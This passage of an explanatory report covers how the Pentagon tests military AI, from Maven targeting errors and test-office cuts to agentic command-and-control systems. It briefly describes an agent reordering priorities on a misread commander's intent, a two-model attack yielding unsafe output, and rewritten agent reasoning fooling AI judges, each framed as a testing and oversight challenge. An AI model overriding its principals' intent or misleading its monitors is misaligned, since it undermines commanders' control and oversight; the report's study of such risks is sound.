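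Talbert illustrates this with an exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's cameras for the side playing the enemy. A man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered. The AI did not recognise him, so it ranked that camera's footage below other footage. When another sensor later suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst succeeded because the system had kept the footage and a second source gave a reason to look at it. Talbert presents the case as an illustration rather than proof.

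Commanders did not see everything before Maven either. A staff of 2,000 also discards most of what it collects, and a tired analyst can overlook a vehicle as easily as an algorithm can. Maven may even give commanders more targets to choose from. Probasco found that without it, the Army teams that coordinate strikes had no easy access to satellite data, so they would never have seen many of the targets.

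The objection is a good answer to any suggestion that AI created the problem. But people on a large staff make different errors, so one analyst may notice what another missed, whereas a single algorithm tends to miss the same kind of thing everywhere. An enemy can learn what that is and exploit it, for instance with camouflage or decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

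### Checks that could find what is missing

Testers can look for missed targets among the objects the software rejected. Suppose sensors record 10,000 objects, 500 of which are missile launchers. The software lists 400 objects, and 360 of them are launchers. A commander who checks the list carefully will find it 90 percent correct but will not find the other 140 launchers, which are among the 9,600 rejected objects.

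If analysts examine 200 of the rejected objects at random, they should find about three launchers. That would prove that the software misses some, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the total number missed would run from about 30 to about 415. Analysts can find more launchers per hour by checking objects that the software only just rejected, or those for which two sensors gave conflicting results. They would still need some random checks, because the software can reject a well-disguised launcher with high confidence.

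Another method is to have a small team search part of the area without seeing the software's list. If the team finds 50 launchers and 36 are also on the list, the software is catching about 72 percent. This estimate will be too high if the same camouflage hides launchers from both the team and the software. Neither method can find a launcher that no sensor recorded.

The school was on the list, so reviewing rejected candidates would not have saved it. The analyst's note was missing. To catch that kind of omission, reviewers need the evidence against a target as well as the evidence for it. Maven could show how old each classification is and when someone last compared it with a new image. A second reviewer could start from recent images without knowing what the database called the site. Someone who saw only a 2018 image with a football pitch and play markings might well have suspected the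 site was a school.

Talbert proposes several safeguards for the approval stage. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. Analysts should record a judgement before they see the AI's confidence score, as the West Point cadets gave answers before seeing advice. The commander should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert accepts that these steps require time and staff, and that some would be impractical in missile defence.

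They would probably improve decisions about the targets on a list, but they do less to address omissions. A commander asked to write one sentence about Minab could have repeated the record's error that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility. Talbert therefore also wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or how uncertain its output is. Commanders planning a strike on a fixed building usually have time to read this information.

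Exercises like Scarlet Dragon could show which of these checks work. The organisers could plant some old records in a target list, including a former barracks that recent images show is now a clinic, and count how many reach the commander. They could run the same list with and without each check. This would also measure how often a team correctly decides not to fire, which speed and hit rates don't capture.

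### What reached the developers

After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the developers acted on at least one lesson within months, much sooner than Patriot's test findings led to changes. But there are no public figures on how many bad records the functions catch or miss.

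The functions could also strengthen the habit that officials criticised, which was relying on the software to catch errors. Before the strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven flagged outdated intelligence. Now that it does so at least some of the time, they have more reason to rely on it and may check less carefully for the errors it misses. Testers could measure how often such errors get through by planting outdated records in the system.

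Developers could not fix everything that went wrong. Connecting the analyst's notes to the targeting database requires decisions by the agencies that own them, and only the Pentagon can reverse the cuts to its civilian-harm teams. It had built up those teams in response to an earlier mistake, a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

Other commands and companies can learn little from an unpublished inquiry. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials said the main report had been almost complete for months but senior Pentagon staff wanted to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.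 The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Members of both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release, though the House version would send it only to the Armed Services Committee.

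## Pentagon test rules, staff and automated testing since 2025

Planting outdated records in Maven to see which ones reach a commander would take testers, time and a rule requiring it. In February 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on testing how well people understand and supervise AI. Three months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts in the office that independently oversees weapons testing, and in January 2026 he ordered the department to adopt new AI models within 30 days of their release. The Pentagon has since asked companies to automate part of the testing, but it has not publicly shown a working system.

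### When users take part and what testers measure

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises government teams that run developmental tests to put AI in front of operational users "early and often". Users can try mock-ups of the screen before developers finish the software and help work out how a unit would use it. Testing should continue after the system enters service and cover the users as well as the software, because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over their tasks.

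In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, who wrote CNAS's study of AI testing, gives an example of a problem caused by late involvement. When DARPA moved its dogfighting AI from the simulator to a real aircraft, test pilots switched it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited people in simulation. Wallin was presumably describing early flights, since the pilots never had to take over in the 2023 dogfights.

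The guidebook lists 13 things to assess about users and their work with the system, taken from a framework by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). These are seven of them:

| Subject | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental model | Find out how well users can predict what the system will do |
| Awareness of limits | Check what users know about where the system fails |
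| Situation awareness | Measure it by more than users' own reports |
| Trust and reliance | Compare how much users rely on the system with how well it performs |
| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Unexpected behaviour | Let people use the system freely and follow up on surprises |
| Quality of training | Assess ordinary users, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

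In its studies of pilots' trust, DARPA left comparing reliance with performance for later. Testing with ordinary users matters because a hand-picked crew may catch errors that a typical crew would miss.

If a person's job is to stop the AI when it misbehaves, testers should time how quickly the necessary information reaches that person. They should also check whether the person still monitors well when overworked, tired or bored. Hawley's work with Patriot crews suggests that boredom is the hardest of these to reproduce in a short test.

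The CDAO knew of no ready-made measure of unexpected behaviour or of how well an AI's explanations help users. The guidebook advises testers not to commit to measuring situation awareness unless they will have the resources. This is sensible, but a programme short of money could then drop one of the most useful measures.

The guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because people vary and the phrase could mean the best person or the average one. The Air Force's DASH 3 results have this problem because they compare the best tool with the crews as a whole.

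### How findings reach developers

Under the guidebook, testers pass what they learn to designers, programme managers and the people who decide how units will use the system. The aim is to do this while all of them can still change their plans.

One of its examples is a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the company only for catching attacks, training will heavily penalise missed attacks and the detector will tend to give more false alarms, perhaps so many that nobody can use it. Developers generally cannot work out on their own which errors are acceptable in a mission. A commander can tell them how many false alarms are acceptable for each attack caught, and that judgement then influences every alarm the detector gives.

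Testers may need records of what the AI decided and why, measurements of users under stress, and typical users to take part in tests. A company might not have to provide any of these unless its contract requires it. Without the records, testers could see a crew make a mistake but struggle to show whether the model, its data or the screen caused it.

All of this is advice, so a manager can receive a finding and leave the software unchanged. Binding policy has been weaker on this point. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and getting feedback from users throughout development. The policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked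 these practices. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require continuous user input in its test plans, saying its policy already told programmes to work with fleet operators.

The first edition of the guidebook also leaves most of the problems of generative AI to later editions, though the Pentagon is now adopting generative models faster than any other kind.

### The assumption that a person will catch the error

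*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a session at an international conference in Seoul. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said that many systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check effectively whether people do. Testers also often ignore the opposite case, in which a person overrides a machine that was right.

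Their report describes an AI that is 95 percent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct. It may do worse in practice than a 90 percent reliable AI that works better with its user. To see how, let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overrides. Then

share the team gets right = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

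The operators' figures below are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right (*a*) | 95% | 90% |
| Operator corrects an error (*c*) | 20% | 70% |
| Operator overrides a correct answer (*o*) | 2% | 2% |
| Team is right | 94.1% | 95.2% |

The team with system B does better, although system B itself makes twice as many errors as system A. With system A, the operator makes the results slightly worse. Testers who evaluated only the software would have chosen system A.

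Measuring *c* and *o* requires human participants, and Helmer and colleagues expect most tests to get tens of them at best. Suppose 30 operators each face one planted error with system B and 21 correct it. The 95 percent confidence interval for *c* runs from about 52 to 83 percent, which puts the team's result between 93.4 and 96.5 percent. The testers could not be confident that system B was better, even if they knew system A's result exactly. Simulated operators would make larger tests possible, but Helmer said nobody yet had a validated way to simulate people's behaviour.

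Like the guidebook, the proposals from Seoul call for involving users early and continuing to test after fielding. They put more emphasis on treating the person as part of the system, so that a requirement would specify what the person and machine must achieve together. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Dstl, added that test results should reach the people who use the system and decide when to use it. Testing should also restart when conditions change, in the war zone if necessary. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence needed test results of this kind.

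There is not yet agreement on what human-centred testing of military AI is. When the organisers asked the audience, more people rejected than accepted the description that it measures human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing.

### The 2025 cut to the test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. The office oversees operational tests and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval.

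On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review, which found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 80 percent of the office's cost of roughly $377 million.

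Accounts differ on how many civilians worked at the office. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News put the civilian workforce at 118, and a defence official's figures in Military Times (2025) put it at 82. By any of these counts, the order removed well over half of the civilians. It also ended all contractor support, including from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that analysed tests for the office.

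Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office therefore had about two programmes per civilian post before the cut and nearly four after it. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload, because they count administrators but not military staff or contractors. Some programmes also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

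GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The loss of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they were covering more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded problems.

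People who have just lost colleagues have a motive to say this, and GAO reported a risk but no case of a faulty weapon getting through testing. Such a case would be hard to find, though, because the people who used to look for undocumented faults have left.

The order reduced the number of independent officials who could notice that a service had ignored what soldiers and pilots said in tests, although it did not stop them from taking part. Reports of Patriot's false tracks reached the Army before the Iraq war, but the Army did not warn its crews.

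### New models within 30 days

The Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memo in January 2026 to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". The memo created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth included test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would treat as "operational risks".

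Congress requires some operational testing by law, and the board cannot waive that. But most of the detailed rules on testing AI with users come from the Pentagon's own instructions and manuals, so the board presumably could waive many of them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the rules the board has waived.

The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release. War on the Rocks points out that the strategy left the method to later guidance. Thirty days is enough for some testing with users, since the Air Force's sprints take about two weeks, not counting the time organisers spend writing scenarios beforehand. But it is much shorter than the 90-day cycles in which soldiers and developers improved Maven, and it leaves little time to fix the problems users find.

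The department has adopted AI quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it. On 1 May the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

Testing has moved more slowly. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed its own July deadline to demonstrate its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June also called for new models within a month. It made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars and ordered standard test methods, but it did not name an office to provide assurance or fund it.

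The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which works on testing and monitoring, had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council for sharing problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

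Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a committee of senior officials to form policy on evaluating AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. War on the Rocks says that the Pentagon currently relies on benchmarks that the vendors supply, and that no office can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required.

### The call for a common test system

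In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a system that could test any vendor's AI. It ran the call, named MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the system's two parts, a harness and a set of benchmarks. The harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks and records the scores. The benchmarks are the tasks, which cover work at every level of secrecy.

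The harness would have to test models under stress and on failing networks. It would also run automated attacks, such as prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Experts would use it to assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The aim, quoted by the journalist Michael Peck, is to find out whether teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The Air Force has not published that comparison for its battle managers, but a common system could make such comparisons routine.

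The benchmark makers would identify which abilities matter for a mission, break them into measurable tasks and define the scoring. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that benchmarks must resist gaming, in which a developer tunes a model to the test rather than the job. Each step needs people who know the job. If the benchmark leaves out a commander's reason for wanting a hill, the harness will give high scores thousands of times to plans that ignore it.

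Proposals were due by 24 March. By early December 2026 the unit did not appear to have announced a winner, and nobody had publicly described a finished system. Work may be going on in secret, but the public has no evidence yet that the harness can do what the call describes.

Some automation is unavoidable at the pace the strategy requires. Suppose eight companies each release four models a year, and a trial of one model in one job takes 24 operators two days. The 32 trials needed to test each model in one job would take 1,536 operator-days a year, the work of about seven full-time people. That is feasible, but testing every model in 50 different jobs would take about 350 people. A harness could run automatic checks on every model in every job, and testers could save the operators for models whose behaviour had changed or for jobs where an error could kill someone.

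This would work only if the automatic checks detected the changes that matter to people. A new model might make as many errors as the old one but explain them more persuasively. Its accuracy score would stay the same while operators caught fewer of its mistakes. Testers would therefore still need to run some trials with people even when the scores showed no problem.

### Military clinicians and medical chatbots

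An earlier Pentagon project shows how people can supply an automated system with better tests. In autumn 2024 the CDAO and the military health system had clinicians and healthcare analysts red-team three large language models, which means deliberately searching them for failures. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the exercise.

Participants tested the models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. More than 200 people took part and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The CDAO had run a similar exercise in spring 2024 that offered money for findings, according to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

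The 800 findings show that clinicians could find many possible problems in a limited exercise. They don't show how often the models failed, because the official accounts don't give the number of conversations or of duplicate findings, and the participants were looking for problems.

The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing future models, according to Fox in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. If a clinician noticed that a summary had left out a patient's allergy, for example, testers could write 100 notes that each mention an allergy and automatically check whether every new model's summaries include it. Such a test would still be useful now that the three models from 2024 are obsolete.

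The clinicians finished their work, but it is unclear how far the plan got after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the datasets, or to have said whether the clinicians' findings led anyone to correct the models or change a decision to use them.

### Whether to test less or test faster

Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failures in what it buys so that troops face less danger from fighting with old equipment. The deaths at Dhahran in 1991 illustrate that danger, because the patch that Patriot needed already existed. Slow installation caused the delay, but a long test would have had the same result.

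Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said at the launch of Wallin's study that AI needs regular updates in wartime, perhaps within hours or days. Without them, he said, it becomes outdated and the enemy learns to corrupt it, and it could end up "worse than not having AI in the first place". Wallin wants more testing with operators, but also worries that the Pentagon will move too slowly if it tests personnel software by the same criteria as weapons.

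Some existing delays are hard to defend. War on the Rocks reports that getting permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time its developer may have replaced the model several times. But that process checks whether the system is secure enough for the network, so removing people who oversee operational tests does not shorten it.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the test office, make the opposing case in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They support automated testing and say they invested in it while in office, but they object to the order of the changes. If the Pentagon removes experienced testers before reliable tools exist, it may have neither. Carmakers test virtual vehicles successfully, but a car is a much simpler problem than drones, ships and networks from many contractors facing an enemy who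 adapts. They say few projects have shown that model-based methods can do real operational testing.

They also argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. This is plausible for a new weapon but less so for generative AI, since more than a million people started using GenAI.mil within months. With generative AI, the greater danger may be that people trust a system nobody has tested properly.

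Schmidt and Guertin are defending an office they used to run, but events so far support their warning. Eighteen months after the cut, the Pentagon has far fewer independent overseers and has announced no automated system to make up for the loss.

Neither side is right in every case, because the value of a test depends on the harm caused by the delay and on what the test might find. Suppose an update would save one life a week and a test would delay it by six weeks, losing six lives. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the test would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, testing saves ten lives on average, more than the delay loses. If the chance is 1 in 50, it saves only four. A test that took one week would be worth running in either case.

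Faster tests would therefore address part of both arguments, and some of the proposals for them keep operators involved. Schmidt and Guertin suggest releasing small updates that front-line units try against AI-generated scenarios, with proven systems still available. Shanahan imagines a trained tester in each unit, wearing a patch like those of Air Force Weapons School graduates. Both ideas suit software that a unit can switch back to the previous version when something goes wrong. They offer less protection when the first sign of a fault could be a missile launch, so systems with that risk have to be tested before units use them.

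## AI agents in command and control

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that prepare options for commanders. It had not yet announced a winner for its common test system. The agents that flew the X-62A controlled one aircraft and had a narrow task, whereas agents built on large language models can search databases, use other software, hand tasks to further agents and retain information from one week to the next. This range of actions makes them useful to a headquarters, but it also prevents testers from listing in advance everything they might do.

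### What the Pentagon has announced

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The CDAO leads the project with the US commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents.

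MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting. The project aims to put agents inside command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Department of War's January strategy had described uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

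The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. But as with Maven, the software will have done much of the selecting before a commander sees anything.

The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding but does not name the testers or their criteria. Six weeks earlier, the head of the CDAO had described the project to Congress without mentioning how anyone would test it (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Stanley wrote that the question about the AI used in the Iran campaign was no longer whether it worked but how to extend it to more than three million users. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a test plan or any results for Agent Network, though it may have done classified work.

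Little is known about the oversight either. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the project says that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The number of agents is also uncertain. Stanley counted over 60,000 on GenAI.mil in May, while a news report that month put the figure in the hundreds of thousands, perhaps because it counted something different. Most of these agents presumably do office work.

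### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Even if the Pentagon keeps its promise, the tests may reveal less about agents than they would about older software. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them about the system being tested, and concluded that all eight hold less well for agents.

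They divide confidence in a system into three parts: a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence testers observed, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a programme claims that its planning agent keeps supply convoys out of range of enemy artillery, and its evidence is that the agent did so in all 200 test scenarios in June. The argument connecting the two has to be that the agent in use in October will behave like the one tested in June. If the agent has since gained two new databases and four months of memories, someone needs to defend that argument. Otherwise the programme can meet every testing requirement and still have little reason to trust the agent.

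The table lists the eight assumptions, with examples mostly adapted from the review's scenarios.

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for the rest | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected an hour before it starts |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and reports to consult |
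| The set of connected systems stays the same | An ally's system joins after the tests |
| Repeated runs are samples from one stable process | A small difference early in a run affects every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
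| Parts that work alone will work together | Agents for supply, strikes and reconnaissance each write a sound plan, but put the same units in different places |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

An agent's memory can invalidate test results as it changes, but the customer wants the agent to remember. In one scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensors' observations, and the officer taking over cannot tell which are which. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but the next watch would lose the continuous picture.

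Models can also behave very differently in combination than they do alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone. The attacker set out to exploit the combination, so the 43 percent figure does not predict how often a headquarters' agents would fail.

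Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from published descriptions of agents and testing methods, and from a dozen interviews, mostly with people they knew. They did not test any agents themselves. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

### Why two runs can give different plans

In the review's planning scenario, an agent receives a campaign objective, divides the work among specialised agents and combines their answers. Each step builds on the output of the one before. Two staffs can therefore give the system the same problem and get different plans after different waits, even if neither staff makes a mistake.

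Suppose a plan takes 20 steps and the agent makes its usual choice at each step 95 percent of the time. If the steps were independent, about 36 percent of runs would follow the usual path throughout (0.95²⁰). Real steps are not independent, because an unusual choice at step 3 changes the problem at step 4.

An AI planner can produce different plans for the same problem, so an expert cannot judge it from one plan. Testers would have to run the same problem perhaps 20 times, with the same software version, tools and starting memory, and have experts rate every plan. If 18 plans are acceptable and two send a convoy through a minefield, a single test would have had a 90 percent chance of missing the danger. The ratings also give testers a baseline for later comparison. If they repeat the exercise a month later and half the plans are unacceptable, the system has probably changed.

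Without such a baseline, testers can mistake chance for improvement. According to research cited in the review, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

An AI agent may write different plans for the same problem. Two human staffs would also differ, and few commanders would call that a fault. Testers could give the same problem to several staffs and check whether the agent's plans vary more than theirs. Variation helps a commander who asked for several options. It is more dangerous when neighbouring headquarters each receive a different plan and assume they have the same one.

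### Sound adaptation or misread intent

In another scenario, an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities without being asked. The agent could give the same instruction whether new intelligence justifies the change or the agent has misread the commander's intent.

Suppose a commander wants to hold a bridge so that reinforcements can cross it, and the agent moves the artillery protecting the bridge five miles away to a ford. A good subordinate would do the same after receiving a new report that the bridge had collapsed and the reinforcements would use the ford. But if the agent moved the artillery because it thought the commander wanted to stop the enemy from crossing the river, it has left the reinforcements unprotected.

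Richard and colleagues found no accepted test for telling such cases apart, but some of the methods they describe could help. If testers have recorded everything the agent received, they can replay the run from that record, with and without the report about the bridge. Because runs vary, they would need perhaps 20 replays of each version. If the guns move in 19 runs with the report and two without it, the report probably prompted the move. If they still move in 18 runs without it, something else did, and testers should look at how the agent interpreted the commander's intent. Someone who knows why the commander wanted the bridge then has to judge whether that interpretation was right.

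A replay shows how the recorded version of the agent behaves, which may differ from the system now in the field. It is still better evidence than the agent's own explanation. In another study the review cites, researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but left their actions unchanged, and AI judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 percent. A persuasive explanation may mislead officers just as easily.

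### The rubber-stamp problem

Richard and colleagues call human supervision of these agents the largest gap, but they evaluate methods only for the other seven assumptions. They explain that supervision has to be studied in experiments with people, which their review did not cover, and that researchers must measure how well a system performs before they can tell whether an officer relies on it too much. Their review therefore gives no grounds for predicting whether the promised human oversight of Agent Network will work.

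They describe how oversight could fade unnoticed. In their scenario, a system keeps proposing new tasks for units as their status changes, and an officer approves or rejects each proposal. The officer's workload depends on how many proposals the system produces, and the officer has the least time to check them when the fighting is heaviest. Approval rates can rise either because the system has improved or because approving has become routine.

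In terms of *a*, *c* and *o*, the shares used earlier to compare teams of a person and a machine,

approval rate = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

In this invented example, the approval rate rises from 82 percent in January to 92 percent in June.

| | January | June, if the system improved | June, if officers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right (*a*) | 80% | 95% | 80% |
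| Wrong ones rejected (*c*) | 70% | 70% | 37% |
| Right ones rejected (*o*) | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Approval rate | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong ones approved, per 1,000 recommendations | 60 | 15 | 126 |

A commander who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether the number of bad approvals has fallen to a quarter of what it was or more than doubled.

Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the officers' reasons. Counting the rejections does not help distinguish an improved system from officers who have stopped checking properly, because there are about 82 per 1,000 in June in either case. Checking whether the rejections were justified can even mislead, since about 35 of them are correct if the system improved, compared with 74 if the officers became careless. Careless officers look better because they reject little except obvious faults, and many of those remain if the system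 has not improved.

The reasons officers log for rejecting an AI agent's recommendations can help show whether they are still checking them carefully. An officer can write "wrong type of unit" after a glance at the screen, but has to open another record to write "the fuel report is from yesterday". If reasons of the second kind disappear from the log, officers may have stopped checking other records. Those reasons could also disappear because developers fixed the out-of-date reports, so the log alone is not enough to tell whether officers have stopped checking.

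Exercise organisers can distinguish attentive officers from inattentive ones by adding known errors to the queue of recommendations they review. Richard and colleagues suggest a similar test for agents, in which faults are planted in the messages between them to see how far the faults spread. If the organisers inserted 30 wrong recommendations, the attentive officers in the example would reject about 21 and the inattentive ones about 11, a difference too large to be due to chance. Officers may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night, so the organisers should scatter the errors over long shifts and model them on real ones.

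During real operations, a second officer with more time could recheck a random sample of 100 approved recommendations. About two would be wrong if the system had improved, and about 14 if people had stopped checking.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on keeping people in the loop describes a case of rubber-stamping that did not involve AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired people in the United States, called "digital escorts", to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. More time would not have helped them much, because they lacked the knowledge to judge the changes.

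### Pfaff's measures of fit

Testing whether officers catch planted errors requires someone to know which recommendations are wrong. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that there is often no way to know this for plans and forecasts. If software identifies a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check. But a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. A record of past accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust the next plan.

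Pfaff, who directs the US Army War College's research department, would instead judge whether the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits its surroundings well enough to help commanders understand what is happening and adapt. It needs only to be better than the enemy's, not perfect. The longer version, *Fighting with Data* (2026), proposes 13 measures in three groups.

Representational fit covers how accurately and clearly the arrangement presents the battlefield. Its measures include whether the display shows uncertainty and whether the equipment's signals give away its position. Inferential fit covers whether the explanations people and software produce suit the evidence, are consistent and help someone decide. Adaptive fit covers the quality of the resulting decisions and whether feedback leads people to revise their picture of the battlefield, their plan or even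 their goal.

Pfaff writes mostly for people who buy and design these systems, but a commander could apply the same ideas by answering a few questions after an exercise.

| Kind of fit | Question for the commander | Would two commanders agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | When you committed your reserves, which enemy units did your display miss or misplace, and did it mark those positions as uncertain? | Mostly, because the exercise staff know where every unit was |
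| Inferential | Which explanation of the enemy's movements did you act on, what evidence contradicted it, and what other explanations did you see? | Often about the evidence, less often about whether it justified acting |
| Adaptive | After the first surprise, how long did you take to change the plan, and did the change help? | About the time, yes; about whether it helped, perhaps not |

In Pfaff's opening example, sensors detect armoured vehicles spread unusually far apart, and the staff suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences. If the system puts the chance of air defences at 70 percent, a commander willing to act at 60 percent would find the estimate useful, but one who wants 80 percent would not, even if they agreed about every fact. Pfaff concedes that this measure of usefulness may be subjective because it depends on how much risk a commander will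 accept. Organisers could at least recognise this kind of disagreement if they asked commanders for their thresholds before the exercise.

Pfaff reports no test of whether raters agree. Organisers could test this by having two commanders study the same recording and answer separately, before either learns how the battle ended. The planners in *MA-Bench* agreed only moderately about concrete pass/fail requirements, so agreement on broad questions about fit would probably be no better.

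The proposal also has a version of the rubber-stamp problem. Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to score the measures in every decision cycle and watch the trend, but they are part of the arrangement they are scoring. If they gradually come to see the battle as the software presents it, their scores could rise without their decisions improving. As a check, officers from another unit could score some of the same cycles. A staff without the agents could also fight the same exercise, which would show whether the agents had helped.

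### Whether people make fast systems worse

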